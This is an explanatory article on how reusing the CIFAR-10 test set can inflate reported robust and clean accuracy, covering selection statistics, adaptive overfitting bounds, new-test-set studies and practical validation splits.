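Other comparisons give lower values of ρ. The three CutMix snapshots that Rebuffi and colleagues examined each made, on average, 888 errors that neither of the others made. Any two of them therefore disagreed on about 1,800 images or more, so ρ was at most about 0.64. For clean accuracy, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports an overlap between models that implies a ρ of about 0.6. Models with different augmentation or weight decay are probably less alike than reruns of one recipe, so 0.8 is a reasonable middle value, but it is not a measured constant.

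### Settings that really differ

The calculation so far also assumes that every setting is equally good, which is the worst case. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that real differences between models can only reduce the excess. If one setting is clearly better than the rest, it wins regardless of luck, so its score is unbiased.

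Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show how quickly the excess shrinks as the true values of three options with independent errors move apart. The excess is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original table understated the excess because of a mistake in the simulation.

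For three CIFAR-10 settings with true accuracies of 54.5%, 55.0% and 55.5%, the excess is therefore about 0.27 points instead of 0.42. Correlation makes the reduction much larger. At ρ = 0.8, the chance variation specific to each model has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points, so the half-point gap between neighboring settings is more than two standard deviations, and the excess drops to about 0.04 points.

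This is why choosing on the test set raises the score so little when the choice is between a good weight decay and a bad one, and proportionally more when it is between 0.1 and 0.2 for label smoothing. Zimmer and Karame appear to have compared 100 combinations of optimiser settings on 1,000 test images. If the settings were equally good and ρ were 0.8, the expected excess would be about 1.8 points. Their settings differed enormously, so the actual excess was probably much smaller. Rice and colleagues found a 0.2-point gap between choosing a checkpoint on test images and on held-out images, which fits a choice among a few very similar models.

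Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess in the winning model's score on real language-model leaderboards, using records of which model solved which task. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then rescaled the average difference to the full number of tasks.

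On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for the top score of 79.2%. Selecting the highest score was estimated to have inflated it by 0.9 points. The formula gives about 4.9 points for 173 equally good models with independent errors, but these models differed in ability and made overlapping errors, which reduced the inflation by more than four-fifths. Still, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

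### A guarantee for settings fixed in advance

An average excess doesn't rule out an unusually lucky search. For a guarantee, statisticians use the union bound: the probability that at least one of $k$ scores is badly wrong is no larger than the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities. Combined with a standard limit on the error of a single average (Hoeffding's inequality), this gives

$$\Pr\Big(\max_i |\text{score}_i - a_i| \geq \epsilon\Big) \leq 2k\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

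Setting the right side to 5% and solving for the error $\epsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/2n}$. For 1,000 settings and 10,000 images, this means that, with 95% confidence, every score, including the best one, is within 2.3 points of its true value. The bound holds regardless of how the models' errors overlap or how good the models are. It grows slowly with the number of settings, reaching 3.0 points for a million.

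CIFAR-10's test set is small for measuring many models at once. Mania and colleagues calculated that 50,000 ImageNet images are enough to measure 257,397 models of typical accuracy, with 95% confidence that every measurement is within one percentage point. The same kind of calculation for 10,000 images and 55% robust accuracy allows only one model.

### When choices depend on earlier scores

The union bound applies only if the researcher fixes the list of settings before seeing any test score. Most people look at each score before they choose the next setting, so their later models depend on the test set.

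Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give an extreme example of how much choosing on the test set can raise a score. In a problem with two classes, 1,000 classifiers guess at random. Those that score above 50% on the test set are kept, and their majority vote becomes a new classifier. Each one kept has guessed slightly more than half of the test labels correctly, and the vote adds up those small advantages. On 10,000 images, the vote would score about 57%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. The 1,000 original scores all fall within the union bound, but that bound doesn't apply to the vote, which wasn't one of the original classifiers.

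A limit still exists, and the argument for it uses a tree. Suppose the researcher follows fixed rules, so that the scores so far determine the next model. The first model is the root of the tree. Its score can take $n+1$ values (from 0 to $n$ correct images), and each value leads to a possibly different second model. Each of those has $n+1$ branches, and so on. The complete tree contains every model the researcher could ever have tested, and it doesn't depend on which images are in the test set. The union bound therefore applies to the whole tree, which has about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models instead of $k$.

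| Settings tried | Limit if fixed in advance | Limit if each depends on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 68 points |

(The limits hold with 95% confidence on 10,000 images.)

The possible error grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for fixed settings. For adaptive ones it grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The last figure in the table is useless as a guarantee, because a model with a true accuracy of 55% can't score more than 45 points too high anyway.

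A researcher who reacts differently to 5,512 correct images than to 5,513 is hard to imagine, though, so the real tree has far fewer branches. Suppose the only thing that affects the next choice is whether the latest score beat the previous best. Each model then has two branches, and ten rounds produce a tree of 1,023 possible models. The limit is 2.3 points, the same as for about 1,000 settings fixed in advance, and for 100 rounds it is 6 points. Hardt and Recht give this habit of caring only about improvements as one reason why reusing test sets does less damage than the worst case, along with the similarity of the models people test. (Leaderboard methods such as the Ladder enforce the habit by revealing only clear improvements.)

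### Xu and Liu's bounds for robust accuracy

The adaptive argument above works for any kind of accuracy. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification*, worked out the worst case for robust accuracy. They use "robust overfitting" to mean the effect of reusing test images, not the decline during training that Rice and colleagues studied.

In their setting, there are $n$ test images and $m$ classes, and an algorithm may make $k$ queries. In each query, it submits any classifier and receives that classifier's robust accuracy on the test set. It has access to the test images but not their labels, and it has no information about which labels are likely, as if the labels were random. After the last query, it outputs a final classifier. Let $h(k,n,m)$ be the highest average robust accuracy on the test set that any algorithm can reach. With no queries,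 $h(0,n,m) = 1/m$, which is chance accuracy.

For a small number of queries, the upper bound is

$$h(k,n,m) \leq \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln(n+1)}{nm}}.$$

Once $k$ reaches $n/\big(m(\ln(n+1)+\ln n)\big)$, which is about 54 for CIFAR-10, a different formula applies:

$$h(k,n,m) \leq \frac{1}{m} + \frac{2(k+1)\ln(n+1)+1}{n}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 10$, chance is 10%. The final classifier can score at most 16.4% after 10 queries and at most 28.6% after 100. The bound passes 100% just before 490 queries, so it sets no limit for 1,000 queries. The proof multiplies the number of possible answer sequences, counted much as in the tree above, by the small probability that a fixed classifier would match random labels well.

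Xu and Liu also give algorithms that achieve some of this gain. One starts by labelling every image with the same class, say "truck". It divides the images into blocks, switches one block at a time to another class, say "frog", and checks whether the score goes up. If it does, frogs outnumber trucks in that block, so the final classifier labels the block "frog". Otherwise the label stays "truck". To make the labels robust, the classifier gives every other possible image the label of the nearest test image.

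With 100 queries, this raises the score from 10% to nearly 12%, assuming the images are far enough apart that an attack within the budget never reaches a region with another label. Under the same assumption, Xu and Liu's proof guarantees only 10.4%. For a fixed number of test images from a fixed distribution, their upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors. But with CIFAR-10's numbers, the guaranteed gain is almost fifty times smaller than the upper bound.

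Ordinary tuning differs from this algorithm in two ways. First, the algorithm starts with no knowledge of the labels, so everything it gains above 10% is overfitting. A researcher starts with a network that has learned from 50,000 labelled images and already has a robust accuracy of around 50%, and almost none of that is overfitting to the test set. Second, the algorithm designs each query to extract labels, and its final classifier can be any list of guesses. A researcher can only choose among networks that training produces, and changing the weight decay is an inefficient way to learn the label of a particular test image.

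Deliberate cheating can raise the score even of a good model. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, showed this on ImageNet with a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their attack changed labels only on the images where the model was least confident, choosing between the model's top predictions. After 5,000 queries, clean accuracy had risen by about 3 points. They suspect that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do something this sophisticated by accident. For ordinary tuning, the best-of-k calculation is probably the better guide, with some allowance for adaptive choices.

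### Test images, seeds and unequal tuning

Luck with the test images is only one reason why a new method may look better than it is. The researcher may also have a lucky random seed, or may have tuned the new method harder than its rival. The three are easiest to tell apart by what would make the false gain disappear:

| Source of the gain | It disappears if someone | Does choosing on a clean validation set remove it? |
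|---|---|---|
| Luck with the test images | tests the same model on new images | Yes, on average |
| A lucky seed | trains the model again | No |
| Unequal tuning | tunes the rival just as hard | No |

When training runs differ only in their random seed, much of the difference in their scores comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test set into two halves. The best quarter of the runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the single best run was no better than average there.

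Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance in test scores. Choosing the best of ten seeds by test score would therefore raise the test score by about 0.23 points but true accuracy by only about 0.01. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the comparison with 10,000 runs for each of several settings of a much faster training method, and found that the variance in test scores was at least five times the variance in true accuracy in every case.

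These were ordinary networks, and the ratio could be different for adversarial training. Jordan found substantial real differences between seeds when training was very short or unstable, and adversarial training can be unstable too. Whatever causes the spread, the adversarial reruns had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.28 points, so the best of five seeds would score about 0.15 to 0.3 points above the average.

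Unequal tuning can produce a much larger gap. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) includes these results for plain adversarial training of a network called DS-Net:

| Weight decay | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | 48.28% | 49.69% | 54.14% | 52.67% | 49.69% |

Suppose that two methods, A and B, both have exactly these true accuracies at these five values. The inventor of A tries all five values for A and keeps 0.0005, but runs B at 0.0004, the value that came with B's code. A then appears to be 4.45 points better than B, although the methods are equally good. By comparison, choosing the best of five equally good settings on the test set gains about 0.3 points from luck at ρ = 0.8. The gain from luck would be smaller here because the settings differ in true accuracy.

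A clean validation set doesn't help B. Suppose the inventor of A holds out 5,000 training images and uses them to choose the weight decay. The best value leads the next one by 1.47 points. If the two models disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of that difference is about 0.45 points, so the inventor will almost always pick 0.0005. (This ignores the small effect of training on fewer images.) The test scores of A and B are now both unbiased, but the gap is still 4.45 points and would remain on a million new images. Both scores are correct for those two trained networks, but it would be a mistake to conclude that method A is better. Pang and colleagues warned that a poor weight decay could outweigh whatever a new defence adds, and how TRADES was judged had depended on this kind of mismatch.

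A difference in search size can also produce the gap. Suppose the true accuracies of a method's possible settings have a standard deviation of one point, and the validation set is good enough to find the best one tried. The best-of-k figures then apply to true accuracy. On average, the best of 80 settings is 2.4 points above the method's mean and the best of six is 1.3 points above, so two equally good methods would end up more than a point apart. Li and Spratling tried up to 80 settings for IDBH and six for CutMix, and IDBH led by 1.0 points on the ResNet-18. The one-point spread is a guess, so this doesn't show that IDBH's lead came from the larger search, but it easily could have. If the settings were equally good and ρ were 0.8, luck with the test images would explain only about 0.3 points of such a lead.

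*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines performance in a way that makes the amount of tuning explicit. The paper is about searching for better prompts for language models, but the definition doesn't depend on that. For a system $j$ and a tuning budget $B$, $\theta_j(B)$ is the average performance on new data of whatever the search returns with that budget. Under this definition, one method can be better than another at one budget and worse at a different one. Crop-and-flip, which has almost nothing to tune, may well beat IDBH after one training run each and lose to it after 80 each.

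## Whether CIFAR-10 results have overfitted the test set

Researchers have tuned classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009, so published scores could be well above the classifiers' accuracy on new images. Direct tests have found little or no such inflation in clean accuracy. There is less evidence about robust accuracy, and the tests so far couldn't detect inflation of half a percentage point in any single model.

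### A second test set

The most direct test is to collect new images in the same way as the old ones and run existing classifiers on them. Recht and colleagues did this in 2018 with 30 classifiers and a new set of about 2,000 images, called CIFAR-10.1. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 34 CIFAR-10 classifiers and introduced a new ImageNet test set.

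Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, filed under the search term used to find it. The researchers looked up these terms and kept the 25 most common for each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. A new test set needs a similar mix of terms to be comparable with the original. The most common term for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a test set full of ordinary airliners would contain different kinds of images.

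One researcher did the job of the paid students, picking about 9,000 candidates from Tiny Images under the original instructions. A second did the job of the CIFAR-10 team and removed unclear pictures. They then sampled the final set so that each search term had the same share as in CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished, so which images the models got right couldn't affect the selection.

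All the classifiers did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| cuda-convnet (an early network) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
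| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%.$$

The slope has a 95% confidence interval of 1.63 to 1.76, so each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one.

### Overfitting or harder images

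To see what could cause the drop, write $A_S$ for a model's accuracy on the old test images and $A_{S'}$ for its accuracy on the new ones. Let $A_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $A_{\mathcal{D}'}$ be its true accuracies on the two sources from which the images came. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_{\mathcal{D}}) + (A_{\mathcal{D}} - A_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (A_{\mathcal{D}'} - A_{S'}).$$

The first term is the adaptivity gap, which is positive if researchers have tuned the model to the old images. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new images are harder. The third is chance variation in the new sample, which is too small with 2,000 images to explain a drop of 8 points.

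Nobody can separate the first two terms for a single model, but they should behave differently across models. Recent models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning caused the drop, their lead over older models should shrink on new images. In the 2018 results, the lead grew instead. The best model led a standard ResNet by 4 points on the old images and by 8 on the new ones. Adding Cutout to one Shake-Shake network gained 0.12 points on the old test set and about 1.5 on the new one.

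The slope of 1.69 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model at 98% has little room to fall. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for this. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a classifier with skill $s$ gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Its accuracy is then

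$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the normal scale, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. The seven models in the table fit this closely. Their accuracies fall by between 0.42 and 0.47 on this scale, with no trend from the weakest model to the strongest.

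So the better models probably aren't any more resistant to the new images, and they lose fewer points mainly because they started closer to 100%. The argument against overfitting still works on this scale, since the heavily tuned recent models should have moved down further than the random features, and they didn't. (The researchers offer the difficulty model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.)

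It is harder to say what makes the new images difficult. Recht and colleagues tried several explanations:

- About 800 of the original test images have a near-duplicate in the training set. Leaving them out would lower a score of 93% by only about 0.6 points.
- A search over learning rate, dropout and weight decay raised a VGG network from 85.3% to 85.8% on the new images. The grid had 175 combinations, so luck alone could account for the half point.
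- Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another.
- Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets and did about equally well on each.

The best clue comes from ImageNet. The researchers made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of pictures, varying only how often paid workers had to choose a picture for its class before it could be included. All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest. Small differences in how people pick images can therefore change accuracy substantially, and the researchers' main hypothesis is still that such differences explain the CIFAR-10 results.

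### A check without new images

Recht and colleagues only briefly report the most informative experiment on test-set tuning. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts of 10,000. They used each part in turn as the test set and trained on the other four parts plus the official test images. This kept the training set the same size, and there was no distribution gap because all the images came from the original collection.

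This kind of cross-validation was run to see whether it would have predicted the drop on the new images, and it wouldn't have. It also tests for adaptive overfitting. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the official test images, the same networks should do worse on images researchers hadn't used to rank models.

| Model | Official test set | Five other parts | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
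| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5% to 94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.0% to 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2% to 97.4% | 93.0% |

In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the network did slightly better on the other part. Because the five parts cover 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference between a network's official score and its five-part average is about 0.2 to 0.3 points. An inflation of one point would have been obvious, and an inflation of half a point would probably have been visible.

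The experiment covers only three networks, all trained without attacks. Some of their designers may also have held out training images for validation, in which case those images may already have influenced the designs. The same rotation would work for robust accuracy, though each method would have to be adversarially trained five times.

### The case of an equal loss for everyone

Recht and colleagues point out that their new images can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The ranking would still hold, and later models would lose no more accuracy than earlier ones. They say that testing for this probably requires a test set from exactly the same source, not one collected separately. The rotation experiment comes close to that and suggests that any shared inflation is small.

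Kaggle contests offer a similar test on a larger scale. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, and their scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle entrants know that the hidden part will decide the result, so they have a reason to avoid overfitting that CIFAR-10 researchers don't have.

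In 2019, Roman Werpachowski, András György and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a test that needs no new data. They make adversarial examples from the original test images and weight the results to correct for the change in the images. If a classifier doesn't depend on the test set, the weighted error rate should differ from the ordinary one only by chance, so a large enough difference is evidence of overfitting. On ImageNet classifiers, the method correctly detected overfitting to the training images but found no overfitting to the test images.

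### Robust accuracy on new images

None of these studies tested robust accuracy. Recht and colleagues ran the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues on the new images, but without adversarial perturbations. Its clean accuracy lay almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks.

Croce and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on RobustBench models using CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, a set in the same format as CIFAR-10 that adds pictures from ImageNet. They describe a clear positive correlation between models' robustness on CIFAR-10 and their robustness on the other two sets.

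The correlation is good evidence that the large gains on the leaderboard are real, but much weaker evidence that the small ones are. Robust accuracy varies by tens of points between models, so the correlation would look nearly the same even if tuning had added a point or two to some scores.

A larger study followed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 396 CIFAR-10 models trained for the 8/255 budget. Their new images came from four sources:

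- CIFAR-10.1.
- CIFAR-10.2, a second attempt to reproduce CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, with 2,000 test images. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), it differs from the original because of changes in how people filtered the pictures.
- The ImageNet part of CINIC-10, of which they used 10,000 images.
- CIFAR10-R, which has artistic versions of eight of the ten classes.

They also applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, to the ordinary test images. AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so they used an attack called MM5, which is about 32 times as fast. On the ordinary test sets, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

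Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted robust accuracy under most of these shifts, with a straight line explaining more than 90% of the variation. But unlike in the clean results, the more robust models lost more accuracy. The most robust model fell from 70.7% to an average of 44.4% across all the changed images, a loss of 26 points. One of the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18 points.

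There are three reasons to doubt that adaptive overfitting explains this pattern, although the explanation seems to fit because the leading models have probably had the most tuning.

First, more accurate models lose less in the clean results, but robust models wouldn't show this pattern even without overfitting, because their scores are in the middle of the range, far from the 100% ceiling. If attacked images became harder by the same 0.45 on the normal scale, a model at 43% and one at 71% would both lose about 17 points.

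Second, the average gives little weight to the images that resemble CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 count for an eighth each, while the corruptions count for half. A model may well do worse on foggy images than its CIFAR-10 score suggests for reasons unrelated to how its weight decay was chosen.

The third reason is that the leading model lost 8 points more than the weaker one, and ordinary selection could explain only a small part of that difference. Even the best of 1,000 settings gains at most about 1.6 points from luck on average.

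### Do augmentation gains carry over?

Li and colleagues also tested networks that Li and Spratling had trained with different augmentations. This is a closer look at the kind of gain that selection could produce. The "changed images" columns give the average over all the new image sets and corruptions:

| Augmentation | Wide ResNet: CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet: changed images | ViT-B: CIFAR-10 | ViT-B: changed images |
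|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 52.42% | 31.55% | 47.02% | 28.85% |
| Cutout | 53.31% | 31.03% | 49.57% | 30.68% |
| CutMix | 53.89% | 31.71% | 47.45% | 29.89% |
| AutoAugment | 55.10% | 32.17% | 48.11% | 29.78% |
| IDBH | 55.56% | 32.99% | 51.55% | 32.08% |

(ViT-B is a vision transformer, a different type of network.)

Across all the models, one extra point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 corresponds to roughly 0.7 extra points on the changed images. At that rate, IDBH's 3.1-point lead over random crops on the Wide ResNet would shrink to about 2.2 points, but it shrinks to 1.4. CutMix's 1.5-point lead nearly disappears, and Cutout falls behind random crops.

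A search over 80 schedules might cause a shortfall of about the 0.8 points seen for IDBH. However, models trained with IDBH or AutoAugment consistently do unusually badly on noisy images, which could explain the whole shortfall. Li and colleagues suspect that an image operation shared by the two methods is responsible. IDBH has no shortfall on ViT-B, where it leads by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.2 on the changed images, as the general trend predicts. The results on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 alone would be a better guide to overfitting than this average.

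### What 2,000 images can detect

At 55% robust accuracy, a score on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If a researcher's choices had inflated a model's score by half a point, the drop on 2,000 new images would be too small to distinguish from sampling error, even if those images were exactly as hard as the old ones. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 40,000 new images.

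CINIC-10 has enough images for that, but they come from a different source, and this difference lowers accuracy by far more than the inflation in question. Larger sets of new images tend to have this problem.

CIFAR-10.1 is more useful for checking large claims. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) used it to guard against adaptive overfitting when testing two classifiers trained on attacked images whose labels look wrong to people. The classifiers reached 44% and 55% clean accuracy on the new images. Chance is 10%, so 2,000 images were plenty to show that the classifiers had learned something that carries over to new data.

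Comparing groups of models would also be more sensitive than testing one model. If 20 models tuned heavily on the test set were compared with 20 that weren't, luck shared by all the models would cancel out. If the correlation ρ between their errors were 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.2 points, so half a point of inflation could be visible. The comparison would still have to allow for real differences between methods, which put some of the augmentation results more than a point away from the general trend on the changed images.

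### Why reuse has done so little damage

Clean scores show little inflation, which is surprising if thousands of researchers have reused the same test images. Mania and colleagues attribute much of this to the similarity between models, which they measured as the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. The average for 66 ImageNet models was 85%, while 62% would be expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors.

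They then checked whether this also holds within a search. For CIFAR-10, they trained 320 versions of a ResNet-110 with random choices of optimiser, augmentation and network details, and saved ten checkpoints of each. These were much more alike than expected by chance. They also ran DARTS, a program that designs networks by building on the results of earlier ones. Twenty randomly chosen designs averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 93.8% if their errors were independent. The 20 designs that DARTS scored highest agreed on 97.6%.

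Models that agree on nearly every image have nearly the same sampling error on the test set, so the union bound can count a cluster of them almost as a single model, with a small correction for the images on which they differ. For the DARTS networks, this means about 10 to 12 times as many models can be tested with the same guarantee. The argument extends to adaptive searches, where the tree of possible models may contain many near-copies.

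These experiments measured similarity, not inflation, so they support the similarity explanation only indirectly. Recht and colleagues found little reason in their own results to prefer it to another explanation, that researchers mostly react only when a score beats the previous best. Feldman and colleagues add a third explanation, the number of classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right label when there are two classes, but leaves nine possibilities when there are ten. All three effects could contribute.

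Similarity between models should also protect robust accuracy from overfitting to the test set. Li and colleagues found that how often two robust models agree on attacked CIFAR-10 images predicts almost perfectly how often they agree on attacked CIFAR-10.1 images, so the similarity isn't specific to the original test set. Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute, which limits how many settings a group can try.

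Choosing settings by their test-set scores can inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, because robust scores are noisier. A clean score of 96% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, while a robust score of 55% has one of 0.5. With the same number of equally good settings and the same overlap in errors, a search would inflate the robust score about two and a half times as much. An effect too small to notice in clean accuracy could therefore add a few tenths of a point to robust accuracy, as much as some published improvements.

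## Running a study with held-out data

A researcher can avoid this inflation of robust accuracy by making every choice on images held out from the training set and using the test images only at the end. This leaves fewer images to train on, and it takes some work to keep copies of the held-out images out of the training data.

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether CutMix makes an adversarially trained ResNet-18 more robust than crop-and-flip does, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. For CutMix, the researcher searches over the weight decay and the side length of the pasted patch. The scores are made up but realistic in size.

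### 1. Split off the validation images

The researcher draws the same number of images at random from each class, saves their positions in a file, and uses that file for every run of every method. If each run drew its own split, two settings could score differently just because one got easier images.

The common sizes are 1,000 and 5,000 images. At around 50% robust accuracy, a score on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a score on 5,000 has one of 0.7. Comparisons between two settings are more precise than that, because both models face the same images. If the models disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 points with 1,000 images and 0.45 with 5,000. The chance of picking the worse of two settings is then:

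| True gap between the settings | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31% | 13% |
| 1 point | 16% | 1% |
| 2 points | 2% | almost none |

A small validation set may lead the researcher to pick a slightly less robust model, but the test score is still an unbiased measure of that model's robustness. A small validation set is therefore a much less serious problem than a reused test set. Rebuffi and colleagues needed only 1,024 held-out images to find a three-point gain.

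Holding out 5,000 images instead of 1,000 removes 10% of the training set instead of 2%, and attacking all 5,000 after every epoch is slow. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) held out 5,000 images but used only 1,024 of them, attacked with 20-step PGD, to choose the checkpoint within each run. This is a reasonable compromise, because checkpoints from one run are so alike that a small set is usually enough to choose between them.

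One way to check whether the validation set is large enough is to split its images in half and rank the settings on each half. If the top setting differs between the halves, the leading settings are too close to tell apart with this set.

The researcher in the example holds out 500 images per class, which leaves 45,000 for training.

### 2. Keep those images out of everything else

Held-out images are useful only if the model hasn't trained on them in another form. The simplest case is a dataset with several versions of each image. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist corruptions such as blur and fog, using twelve corrupted versions of each image. They held out one training image in fifty, with all its versions. If they had split the 600,000 corrupted images at random, nearly every held-out image would have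 had another version of itself in the training set.

Near-duplicates are harder to find. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image to each test image. One person then checked the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. This turned up 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set. (Recht and colleagues counted about 800, probably because they included any pair that showed the same object in the same pose.)

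An ordinary ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the test images with a duplicate in the training set, but misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on average, and only two networks swapped places in the ranking.

They didn't search for duplicates within the training set, which are the ones that matter for a validation split. If they are equally common there, about 130 of 5,000 held-out images have a duplicate among the other 45,000. The effect on robust accuracy is probably small, because adversarially trained networks don't classify even their training images very well under attack. In the public training log from Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy was about 4 points higher on the training images than on the test images at its peak, and about 16 points higher at the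 end. If the network classifies these duplicates as accurately as its training images, they would raise the validation score by about 0.1 points at the peak and 0.4 at the end, which would slightly favour checkpoints that have already overfitted.

Extra images from outside CIFAR-10 are a bigger risk. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images to their training data, with pseudo-labels from a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. Since CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, anyone who trains on those pictures has to remove the copies of the test images first.

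For the first version of *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images from their training data. They later removed near-duplicates as well, about a million pictures in total, and robust accuracy fell by roughly 0.5 to 2 points in all their experiments. Some of that drop may have come from losing useful pictures that merely resembled a test image, because the filter was so wide. Even so, the leaked near-duplicates may well have raised robust accuracy by more than ordinary tuning on the test set does.

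Researchers disagree on how strict the filter should be. According to *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), the distance threshold that Carmon and colleagues used marks nearly 14 million pictures, including many plain ones with little in them, as copies of the 10,000 test images. A finer method in the same paper removed 24,000 pictures. For *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), the researchers inspected by eye the 100 pictures closest to each CIFAR-10.1 image and found cases such as the same object in a different colour.

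These filters protect a test set, so a researcher with a validation split has to run the same filter against the held-out images. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels should also train only on the remaining 45,000 images.

Image generators cause a similar problem that is easier to miss. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the generator behind the 70.69% record had trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. That protects the test images, but images from a validation split taken from the same 50,000 can leak into the generated data, because generators sometimes reproduce their training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) shows near-copies of CIFAR-10 training images that researchers found among millions of generated pictures.

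The clean solution is to train the generator on the same 45,000 images. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), which is about generators that learn partly from generated images, does this. It holds out 5,000 images, balanced by class, chooses each generator's checkpoint by comparing its output with these images, and uses the test images only for evaluation. A group that can't train a generator could validate on CIFAR-10.1 instead, though it has only 2,000 images and they are harder than the originals.

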